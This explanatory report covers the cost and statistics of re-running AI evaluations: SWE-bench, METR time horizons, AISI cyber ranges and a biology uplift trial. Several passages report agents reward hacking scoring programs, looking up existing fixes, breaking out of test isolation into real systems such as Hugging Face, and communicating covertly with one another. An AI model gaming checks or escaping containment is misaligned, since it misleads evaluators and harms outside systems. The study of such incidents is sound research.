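Detecting smaller differences takes many more runs, which raises the cost quickly. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a tester needs about nine runs of each of two agents to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points. A difference of 1 point takes 36 runs of each. The same calculation applies to checking whether a developer's score is exaggerated. If the developer has also made that many runs, the checker's own runs cost about $14,700 for a 2-point difference and $58,700 for a 1-point difference at the median price. At the highest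 price, the 1-point check would cost $576,000. Hardly any claim about an agent depends on a single point, so most checkers need far fewer runs.

Prices have fallen since those runs. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens in September 2025. A year later, according to the AI vendor Morph, Claude Opus 5 cost $5 and $25, and the more capable Claude Fable 5 cost $10 and $50. If those models used as many tokens as Opus 4.1 did, the $80,000 re-run would cost about $27,000 with Opus 5 and $53,000 with Fable 5. Token use varies widely between models, though, so a checker should measure the time and cost of a few dozen tasks before running the full set.

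The harness also affects the cost. It sends the model the growing record at every step, so providers charge for the same text many times. They charge much less for text they have cached, but some harnesses benefit from this far more than others. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that one job cost $0.08 a run with the agent pi and $1.86 with Claude Code, on the same model and service at September 2026 list prices. Most of the gap came from differences in the share of input that the service read from its cache.

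Re-running these benchmarks also takes staff time. Kapoor and colleagues report that setting up one benchmark could take a person a week, and that running the tasks one after another could take weeks. They then built shared software that, with hundreds of rented virtual machines, cut both jobs to hours. They published the software, so later checkers can avoid much of this work, but it needs maintenance because providers change their services. For example, several harnesses stopped working when OpenAI removed one setting from two of its models.

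### Running fewer tasks

To make these benchmarks cheaper to run, Ndzomga proposes testing new agents only on tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved, since tasks that nearly all agents pass or nearly all fail do little to distinguish them. This removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark.

The smaller sets worked well for ranking agents. Across five ways of testing the idea on eight benchmarks, rankings from the best selection methods had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.96 with the full rankings, where 1 means an identical order. Even in the hardest of these tests, about 90% of pairs of agents were in the right order. Random subsets were less dependable. With 20 random tasks from the SWE-bench subset, the correlation ranged from 0.695 to 0.977 depending on the draw.

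Predicting an agent's score on the full benchmark was harder. Ndzomga measured this with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving every agent the average score. The best methods reached 0.90 when the other agents included some with the same harness. R² fell to 0.65 when the harness was new, and to 0.54 when scores for a random fifth of the agents were predicted from the rest. On one web-browsing benchmark, R² fell below zero. If agents' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, an R² of 0.65 means a typical error of about 9 points, or six times the usual run-to-run variation on SWE-bench Verified.

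A ranking of agents gives a checker little help in confirming a reported score of 80%. Ndzomga advises against using the method for absolute claims about capability. It could still help test a claim that one agent beats another, if their scores aren't close.

A checker with a fixed budget and only the developer's overall score should run every task once before running any task twice. For an agent like DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, one run of all 500 tasks estimates its average score with a standard error of about 1.4 points. Running 100 random tasks five times takes the same number of attempts, but the standard error is about 3.6 points. As with question sets, the checker can avoid the extra error if the developer publishes results for each task. Ndzomga could do this research only because two leaderboards publish such results, and reports that most benchmarks don't.

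### What developers reported about SWE-bench Verified

A checker with enough money still needs to know what to run. SWE-bench Verified appeared in August 2024, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google soon featured scores on it prominently when they announced new models. The companies kept changing how they produced these scores but reported them under the same name.

| Model | Tasks | Runs averaged | Other reported settings |
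|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | – | Command, editing and planning tools |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | 5 | No planning tool; apparently no extended reasoning |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | 25 | Reasoning on |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 500 | 5 | Maximum reasoning effort |
| OpenAI models from o3-mini onwards | 477 | 4 | Few details for some models |
| Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | 10 | Public service; command, file and submission tools |

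Some of these changes matter more than others. The number of runs affects only how precise the average is. If a single run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average of five runs has a standard error of 0.7 points, and the average of 25 runs has a standard error of 0.3 points. A checker who knows how many runs were averaged can allow for the difference in precision.

Leaving out tasks can shift the score. If an agent scores 74.9% on 477 tasks, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 71.5% to 76.1%, depending on how it does on the other 23. In practice the effect is probably much smaller. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, the organization leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its machines, for instance because their tests need internet access. Leaving out the same tasks would have changed GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%.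 OpenAI also blamed technical problems for its missing tasks. To repeat the exact measurement, a checker needs to know which tasks were excluded as well as how many.

The harness matters most. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Bjarnason and colleagues found a much larger effect with Devstral-2, which averaged 63.5% in their minimal harness and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. The gap of almost 29 points is about twenty times the run-to-run standard deviation. Repeating the test would not reveal which harness a developer had used, and averaging more runs in a different harness would only make the mismatch with the developer's score look more certain.

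Some published descriptions of harnesses have been incomplete. When Augment Code built an agent on the design that Anthropic had described for SWE-bench, its engineers had to work out what Anthropic's unpublished "planning" tool did. Their agent scored 65.4%, but they had also added OpenAI's o1 to combine results, so the score doesn't show whether they had reconstructed the tool correctly.

Many outside testers avoid the problem by using their own harness. Vals AI gives every model a single tool for running commands, which makes its comparisons between models fairer. Its score for a model can still differ from the developer's even if both are accurate, because the developer may have tuned its harness to that model. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits together, and the scores of the models it re-tested rose significantly. The gaps between its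 older scores and developers' figures therefore came partly from Epoch AI's weaker elicitation.

Even a full description of the harness may not be enough to reproduce a result, because the model behind a service can change. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's weights without notice while keeping the same name, and that resellers sometimes supplied compressed versions by default.

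### Scores that recur despite flawed tasks

OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. At OpenAI's request, at least six experienced engineers had reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of those tasks, or about 82, which is 16% of the benchmark. One flawed task is to change a program that draws diagrams of code. Its tests load a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the problem report, so many correct solutions fail.

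OpenAI also found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the original fix or specific details of some tasks from memory. The projects are public, and developers often train models on public code.

These findings make the latest scores hard to interpret. Morph lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%. If that covers all 500 tasks, the model failed 25, so it solved at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. The reviewers may have been too pessimistic about some of them. The model may also have learned what the hidden tests required during training, as GPT-5.2 seems to have done on one Django task, where its reasoning mentioned a setting that the problem report didn't explicitly ask for. A checker who re-ran the benchmark would get about 95% in either case.

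OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, human reviewers judged 249 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while a review that relied more on AI agents found 200. Some tests rejected correct solutions, and others accepted incomplete ones.

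Changing the test environment can expose a problem that an exact re-run would repeat. The coding company Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 often looked up existing fixes for SWE-bench Pro tasks. When Cursor hid the projects' later history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

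## Long agent tasks and simulated networks

On a benchmark of 500 short tasks, lucky and unlucky attempts largely cancel out. A test built from long tasks has fewer tasks, and testers can make fewer attempts at each, so a handful of attempts can decide the result. The two best-known examples come from outside checkers independent of the developers. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), an American nonprofit, estimates "time horizons" for new models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and tests whether models can break into them. Hardly anyone else can re-run METR's or AISI's tests.

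### How METR estimates a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed describing a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do, where length is the time a human expert needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. The model usually finishes much faster than the expert would.

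METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable time, it relies mostly on expert estimates. For each new model, METR chooses and adjusts a harness on a small separate set of tasks, then makes six runs of every task in the main set, about 1,000 in all. Finally, it fits a curve to the passes and failures:

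*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)^*β*

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and *β* is 1, the odds of success are 4 to 1 (80%) on a one-hour task, 1 to 1 (50%) on a four-hour task, and 1 to 4 (20%) on a 16-hour task. The fitting software finds the *h* and *β* that make the observed results most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that no family dominates.

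METR estimates the uncertainty in *h* by redrawing task families, tasks and attempts at random many times and refitting the curve each time. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives two reasons for the wide range. The suite contains few very long tasks, and METR more often had to guess how long those take a human. The model also passed many of the longest tasks, which makes it hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to half.

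That interval is too wide a margin for judging a re-run. As with question sets, most of its width comes from the choice of tasks, and a checker would use the same tasks. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a suite had 30 such tasks and the model passed the mixed ones half the time. With six attempts at each task, its average success rate would vary between full runs with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. If each run used 30 newly drawn tasks of the same sort, the standard deviation would be about 7.8 points. A faithful re-run should therefore land much closer to METR's estimate than the published interval suggests.

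### METR's own second measurement

In January 2026, METR moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the other models were no longer available. Most of the new estimates fell inside the old intervals.

This is the closest anyone has come to re-running a large evaluation of this kind, but METR changed the tasks at the same time. It had to, because most of the tasks behind the original estimates took human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). A new value might therefore differ because of chance, the new tasks, or both. The agreement is also a lenient test, because intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction. A model's horizon could fall by nearly half and still count as consistent.

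METR also did both measurements with the same methods, so a mistake in the methods would have affected both. The methods did contain a mistake until March 2026, when METR removed a penalty on steep curves from its fitting software. The penalty had made every curve a little too shallow, which overstated the task length at which the strongest models succeed half the time. Without it, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. Running the models again would not have revealed the error, but an outsider who recomputed the horizons from METR's data could have found it.

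The larger suite was soon nearly saturated too, according to the *Progress Report* for December to February, and in May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) set out METR's latest position in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which is that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Such estimates are imprecise. When METR compared earlier ones with the times people actually took, it concluded that about 80% were within a factor of four, which for a 40-hour estimate means between 10 and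 160 hours.

### Recomputing the horizons from METR's data

METR publishes its analysis code and raw data but, by its own count, only 34 of the suite's 228 tasks. An outsider can therefore recompute every time horizon but can re-run only about 15% of the tasks, which is a poor substitute for re-running the whole suite.

A few tasks can change a model's horizon substantially. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all the tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes on the private ones. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five public AI research tasks. On one of them, the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 had failed every attempt and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Training on the public tasks could have produced this pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR suspects that the model is simply good at optimization tasks like these and that a small suite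 magnifies the effect.

Even results on the easiest tasks can change the estimate. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The model had occasionally failed very easy tasks, and those failures had flattened the whole fitted curve. Without them, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Other reasonable choices of curve lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

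Outsiders have since done their own re-analyses. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold.

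*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the human completion times, which METR's curve treats as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in these times widened the intervals by 14%. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data to do so.

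The published data therefore support claims about the trend better than claims about a single model. If a developer's safety policy required new precautions at a ten-hour horizon, reasonable analysts could disagree about whether Opus 4.6 had reached it, even if they agreed on the result of every run.

### Simulated networks

AISI's simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, involve even fewer tasks and attempts. Each range is one long task in which the agent starts with limited access to a simulated company network and has to work its way to a target. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts,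 compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed the task in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, gentic.news reports 2 of 10, while *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports 3 of 10. They may be counting different sets of runs, and with so few attempts, a difference of one success hardly changes the interpretation.

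In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, AISI announced results on its hardest range so far. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has strong security controls and no deliberately planted weaknesses. Both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the number of runs and their cost. The last column of the table gives the plausible underlying success rates for each result, calculated from the counts.

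| Range | Model | Runs solved | Median time and cost of a solution | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | – | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | – | 26–88% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours, $429 | 72–100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 | 74–100% |

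The doubling from 3 to 6 out of 10 could be luck. Suppose both checkpoints had a 45% chance of finishing any attempt. The chance of exactly *k* successes in ten is then C(10, *k*) × 0.45^*k* × 0.55^(10 − *k*). Adding up the terms gives about a 27% chance of three or fewer successes and a 26% chance of six or more, so neither result would be surprising. If the two checkpoints were equally able and finished nine of their twenty attempts between them, a split at least as uneven as 3 and 6 would occur about 37% of the time.

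The later checkpoint was probably better, since it also finished Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the first checkpoint never did. But the success counts on The Last Ones alone do not establish an improvement. A tester would need about 40 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%. If a developer reported 3 of 10 and a checker got 6 of 10, the difference would not be a good reason for either to accuse the other of error or misreporting.

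The number of completed steps can help, because it distinguishes an attempt that failed at the second step from one that failed at the thirty-first. But it doesn't give 32 independent measurements per attempt, since an agent that gets stuck at one step never reaches the later ones. In Mythos Preview's first result on Cooling Tower, for example, the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI could not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

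Results at the extremes are much easier to confirm. A model with a true success rate of 78% would solve Zero Energy in 12 out of 12 attempts only about one time in twenty, and a model that could hardly ever solve it would essentially never succeed in all 12. Even three or four successful runs by a checker would be strong evidence for the claim of high capability. For GPT-6 Astra, a checker would also want to know what happened to any runs that did not finish. If there was one such run and it would have failed, the success rate was 11 of 12.

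A checker would have to decide whether to repair a mistake in the range. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Re-running the test on the faulty network would probably give the same result, while repairing it would make the test harder. If the models failed in the repaired version, the original count of 12 out of 12 would still be correct, but its significance would change. Because AISI disclosed the fault, readers can allow for it. The network also had automated protection but no human defenders, and AISI had switched off some security features that didn't work well in its simulation, so a re-run would not establish how well the models would do against a real company.

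### Budgets and judgements behind a single figure

Testers have to decide when to stop a long task. On The Last Ones, AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens. AISI's research on these ranges found that raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. A gain of that size would raise an average of 14 completed steps to 22, and those eight steps are more than the difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have gone further with more.

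A test on such a range therefore has no natural end point, and its score depends on the token limit. "3 of 10" means three of ten within 100 million tokens, and a checker with a tenth of that budget might see no successes without contradicting the original result. It helps if the original tester publishes progress at every budget, as AISI does in a chart of steps completed against tokens used. A checker limited to 10 million tokens per attempt can then compare results at that point on the chart. The comparison is less precise above 10 million tokens for some older models, because AISI ran them 15 times up to 10 million tokens but only 5 times up to 100 million.

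The definition of success can matter even more than the budget. Agents sometimes reward hack, meaning they get a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. METR counts such runs as failures, which reduced the estimated horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to about 6 on the same set of runs.

The reduction is right in principle, since a model that tricks the scoring program has not shown that it can do the work. But someone has to decide what counts as a trick and what counts as a clever shortcut. METR flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review each flagged run and decide its score. It also checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish. A checker who re-ran the tasks and relied on the automatic scores would get about 13 hours and might conclude that METR had understated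 the model's ability by half. Another checker with stricter reviewers might get less than 6. To confirm the published figure, a checker needs METR's rules for borderline cases and preferably the original transcripts, which would let the checker simply re-score the disputed runs.

### Where the expense lies

The model's computation is a small part of what these evaluations cost. At the median price per run, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs of Zero Energy came to about $2,000, and GPT-6 Astra's 11 finished runs to about $4,700. Telling a 30% success rate from a 60% one takes 80 runs, 40 for each version, which would cost about $13,400 at GPT-6.2 Astra's price. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A university department could afford any of these sums, and the price of a given level of ability keeps falling.

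The network is harder to reproduce. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. A checker starting from scratch would need similar skills and time, and would end up with a different network. If the models failed on it, nobody could tell whether AISI's result was wrong or the second network was harder.

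AISI could remove most of this cost by lending a checker a copy of the simulated network, but it would have to trust the checker to keep it private. As with private question sets, a leaked copy could end up in training data, and developers could practise on it before being assessed. METR has the same worry about its private tasks, so when it tests an open-weight model, it looks for a hosting company that keeps no record of prompts.

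Human baselines are also expensive, especially for long tasks. If three professionals each spent 16 hours on one task at $100 an hour, timing that task would cost $4,800, and more if some of them failed and METR had to find others. A checker who only wants to confirm a model's score can reuse the published human times. A stricter check of the horizon, testing whether a "12-hour task" takes an expert 12 hours, requires paying people again. METR found that only about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, so timing one person per task would be weak evidence.

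Reviewing transcripts also takes a lot of work. If METR's reviewers had to look at 100 of its 1,000 runs, and two people spent 20 minutes on each, the review would take about 67 hours of work. A single record can also be very long. According to Zorz, the median Zero Energy run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens. Much of that is probably the same text sent to the model again at each step, but the new material in a 15-hour attempt is still far more than anyone can read closely. Reviewers therefore depend on software or another model to find the important parts, and they may overlook anything it doesn't flag.

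These demands also take time. METR estimates that its thousand runs could in theory finish in about a day, but with broken infrastructure, faulty tasks and human review, an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR doesn't manage to measure every notable model, and in May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a published horizon. It is therefore unlikely to repeat many of its evaluations.

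### Work that experts have to judge

A program can check whether an agent has reached a target in a network, but it can't judge the quality of open-ended work such as a research project. Testers ask experts to judge that work, so an outside checker who re-runs the evaluation needs comparable experts as well as the same model and tasks.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. They were unusually good judges because they had worked on the same questions, but another group might have been more generous. A checker could send the saved results to other specialists without paying to run the agents again. Repeating the whole study on newer models is harder because, once the human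 work is published, a later model may have been trained on the answers. The checker would then need new unpublished questions and researchers willing to share them.

Two questions is also a very small sample. An agent that satisfied the authors on 60% of questions would still fail both in 16% of such studies.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025, covers a wider range of work. It gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often people judge the result to be at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two competing or earlier models. A change of judges could easily account for a difference of a few points between two models, but no plausible change would explain the rise from 2.5% to 41.3%.

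Checkers need the verdict on each project, because two panels of judges can disagree about individual projects and still produce similar overall scores. Suppose a second panel rejected a tenth of the projects that the first had accepted, and accepted 5% of those that the first had rejected. The score would only fall from 41.3% to 40.1%, although the panels had disagreed on 7% of the projects. Checkers should also judge the saved work without knowing which model or person produced it, since a judge who expects AI work to be poor may find more wrong with it.

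Some evaluations rely on judges from a single organization. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organization's standard for an employee. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. These judgements are sensible because Epoch AI and METR know what they want from their own staff. But an outsider can't easily apply "useful to METR" without METR's people, and staff elsewhere might want something different. A clear written standard with examples of accepted and rejected work would make the verdicts easier to reproduce, though it would probably never capture everything the experts know.

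### Containing the test

A checker who re-runs a hacking test also has to keep the model inside the test environment, which several of the best-resourced companies failed to do in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models entered real outside systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents.

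A small research group therefore takes a serious risk if it repeats such a test on rented servers. It needs a network with no route to the outside, someone who monitors the agents while they work, and a reliable way to stop them. A run of 15 or 40 hours continues overnight, so monitoring it requires shifts or dependable automatic alarms. The group would also be responsible for any damage. A specialist team spent five months on AISI's network and still misconfigured a router, although the mistake did not let the models out.

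The risk is greatest for versions without safeguards, which are the ones a checker most needs. AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards disabled. A developer has good reason to withhold such a version from anyone who can't contain it, which rules out many otherwise competent outsiders. But a developer that didn't want to be checked could give the same reason. Published requirements for containment would make the two cases easier to tell apart, because a checker who met them could ask why the developer still refused.

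Containment can also change the result. If the original tester let agents download software from the internet and the checker does not, the agents in the re-run have fewer tools and may do worse. The checker can supply local copies of the software the original agents used, but this requires a record of what they downloaded. Without those copies, a lower score on the re-run could come from the stricter isolation, so it would not be good evidence that the original score was too high.

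## Human uplift trials

In a human uplift trial, people do a task themselves, some with an AI model and some without. In question sets, agent benchmarks and cyber ranges, people only set the baseline or judge the model's output. Developers need evidence from uplift trials because a model that answers virology questions well won't necessarily help an untrained person in a laboratory. Repeating a trial requires new people, so the result can differ even when the model is the same.

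### How a randomized comparison works

Suppose 30 of 100 people who use a model succeed at a task, compared with 20 of 100 who don't use one. The model may have helped, or the people who chose to use it may have been more able to begin with. A person can attempt a task for the first time only once, so researchers randomly assign people to one group that uses the model and another that doesn't. Random assignment tends to balance the groups in ability, motivation and experience, as well as in traits that nobody thought to measure. The difference between the groups' success rates therefore estimates the model's effect.

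One draw can still put more of the able people in one group. If *p₁* and *p₀* are the success rates with and without the model, and *n₁* and *n₀* are the numbers of people, then

standard deviation of the difference = √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) / *n₁* + *p₀*(1 − *p₀*) / *n₀*)

The standard error in this example is about 6 percentage points, so a difference of 10 points is weak evidence that the model helps. If a checker repeated the trial with 200 new people, the two results would differ by more than 17 points about one time in twenty. The second trial could easily find no benefit, or a benefit of 20 points, even if neither team made a mistake.

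Running a question set repeatedly makes the score more precise. People in an uplift trial learn from their first attempt at a task, so the main way to make the trial more precise is to recruit more people.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The research nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet alone, and the team blocked every AI tool it knew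 of on their devices, including the AI summaries in search engines. The team registered the trial in advance and graded samples without knowing which group had produced them.

Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials and equipment to use. The five tasks represented skills involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the team used low-risk materials and kept the tasks unconnected. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

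| Task | Succeeded with AI and internet | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. The P value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI either cutting novices' success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

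Active Site acknowledges in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8%, above the other group's. The successes were also concentrated among a few people. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, only about two people in each group would have managed both. A new sample of 153 novices might include more or fewer people who can do both, and random assignment might put most of them in one group.

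Because the main outcome was so rare, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 86% probability that AI helps at least a little. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a registered outcome. But it draws on far more successes than the nine on the main outcome, and it fits the finding that people with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

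In the same data, one conclusion depended on which participants were counted. Among all participants, the difference on the cell task fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant, at 80% against 63% (P = 0.025). A repeat that kept more participants to the end might therefore show a significant benefit on that task even if AI had the same effect.

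### What an identical repeat would find

Active Site planned the trial using pilot simulations that assumed 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. For a difference of that size, 75 people in each group would have given the trial 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of a statistically significant result. Actual success rates were far lower, which reduced the trial's power.

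Hong and colleagues recalculated the trial's power using the success rate they observed without AI. They express effects as odds ratios. The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so five successes and 71 failures give odds of 0.07. An odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds to 0.14, which raises the success rate from 6.6% to 12.3%. The trial had about 36% power to detect an effect of that size, and 73% power for an odds ratio of 3.

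An identical repeat would have an estimated 36% chance of detecting a near-doubling of novices' success (an odds ratio of 2), so it would miss the effect about two times in three. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would need 13 for a significant result under the team's test, but an odds ratio of 2 would produce only nine or ten on average. That test is strict when successes are so rare, so the true chance of detection may be even lower.

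A second null result would add little to the first. If AI doubled the odds, two such trials would both miss the effect about 41% of the time (0.64 × 0.64). If Active Site had found a significant benefit and the true odds ratio were 2, a faithful repeat would usually have failed to reach significance, and readers might have wrongly concluded that the original result was a fluke.

Comparing the two measured differences is better than comparing the two verdicts. Active Site measured a difference of −1.4 percentage points. If the true rates are close to those it measured, an honest repeat would usually land within about 10.5 points of that, so any difference from −12 to +9 points would be compatible with the original result. A checker can also pool the data from both trials, but the power to detect an odds ratio of 2 would still be only a little over 50%.

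A trial would need about 630 people, 315 in each group, to reach 80% power. That is four times as many as Active Site recruited.

A cheaper option is to choose an outcome that about half of the participants achieve. On the cell task, a trial of the original size would detect an odds ratio of 2 about two-thirds of the time. But growing cells is much easier than completing the whole sequence, so a novice who can grow cells may still be far from able to complete the sequence.

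A trial of the original size, 153 people, would detect a difference between success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without about 97% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 superforecasters and experts how they would react if a future trial found that difference. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. But the forecasters did not expect so large an effect soon, and their median prediction for the AI group in a 2026 repeat was 7%. A trial would need more than 1,700 people in each group to distinguish 7% from 5% with 80% power.

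### What a repeat costs

The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year of dedicated work, according to a post published by METR and written by someone who helped run the trial. The author considers the price comparable to that of building well-known biology question sets, and puts VCT at an estimated $0.4 million and LAB-Bench at $2.9 million.

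The comparison is fair for the cost of creating an evaluation, but the cost of re-running it matters more to a checker. An existing question set costs little to re-run, while a laboratory trial needs new participants, supplies and supervision each time. The METR post argues that models soon beat the experts on most question sets, which then lose much of their value and need replacing. This matters for tracking risk over several years, but it doesn't make it any cheaper to confirm one result.

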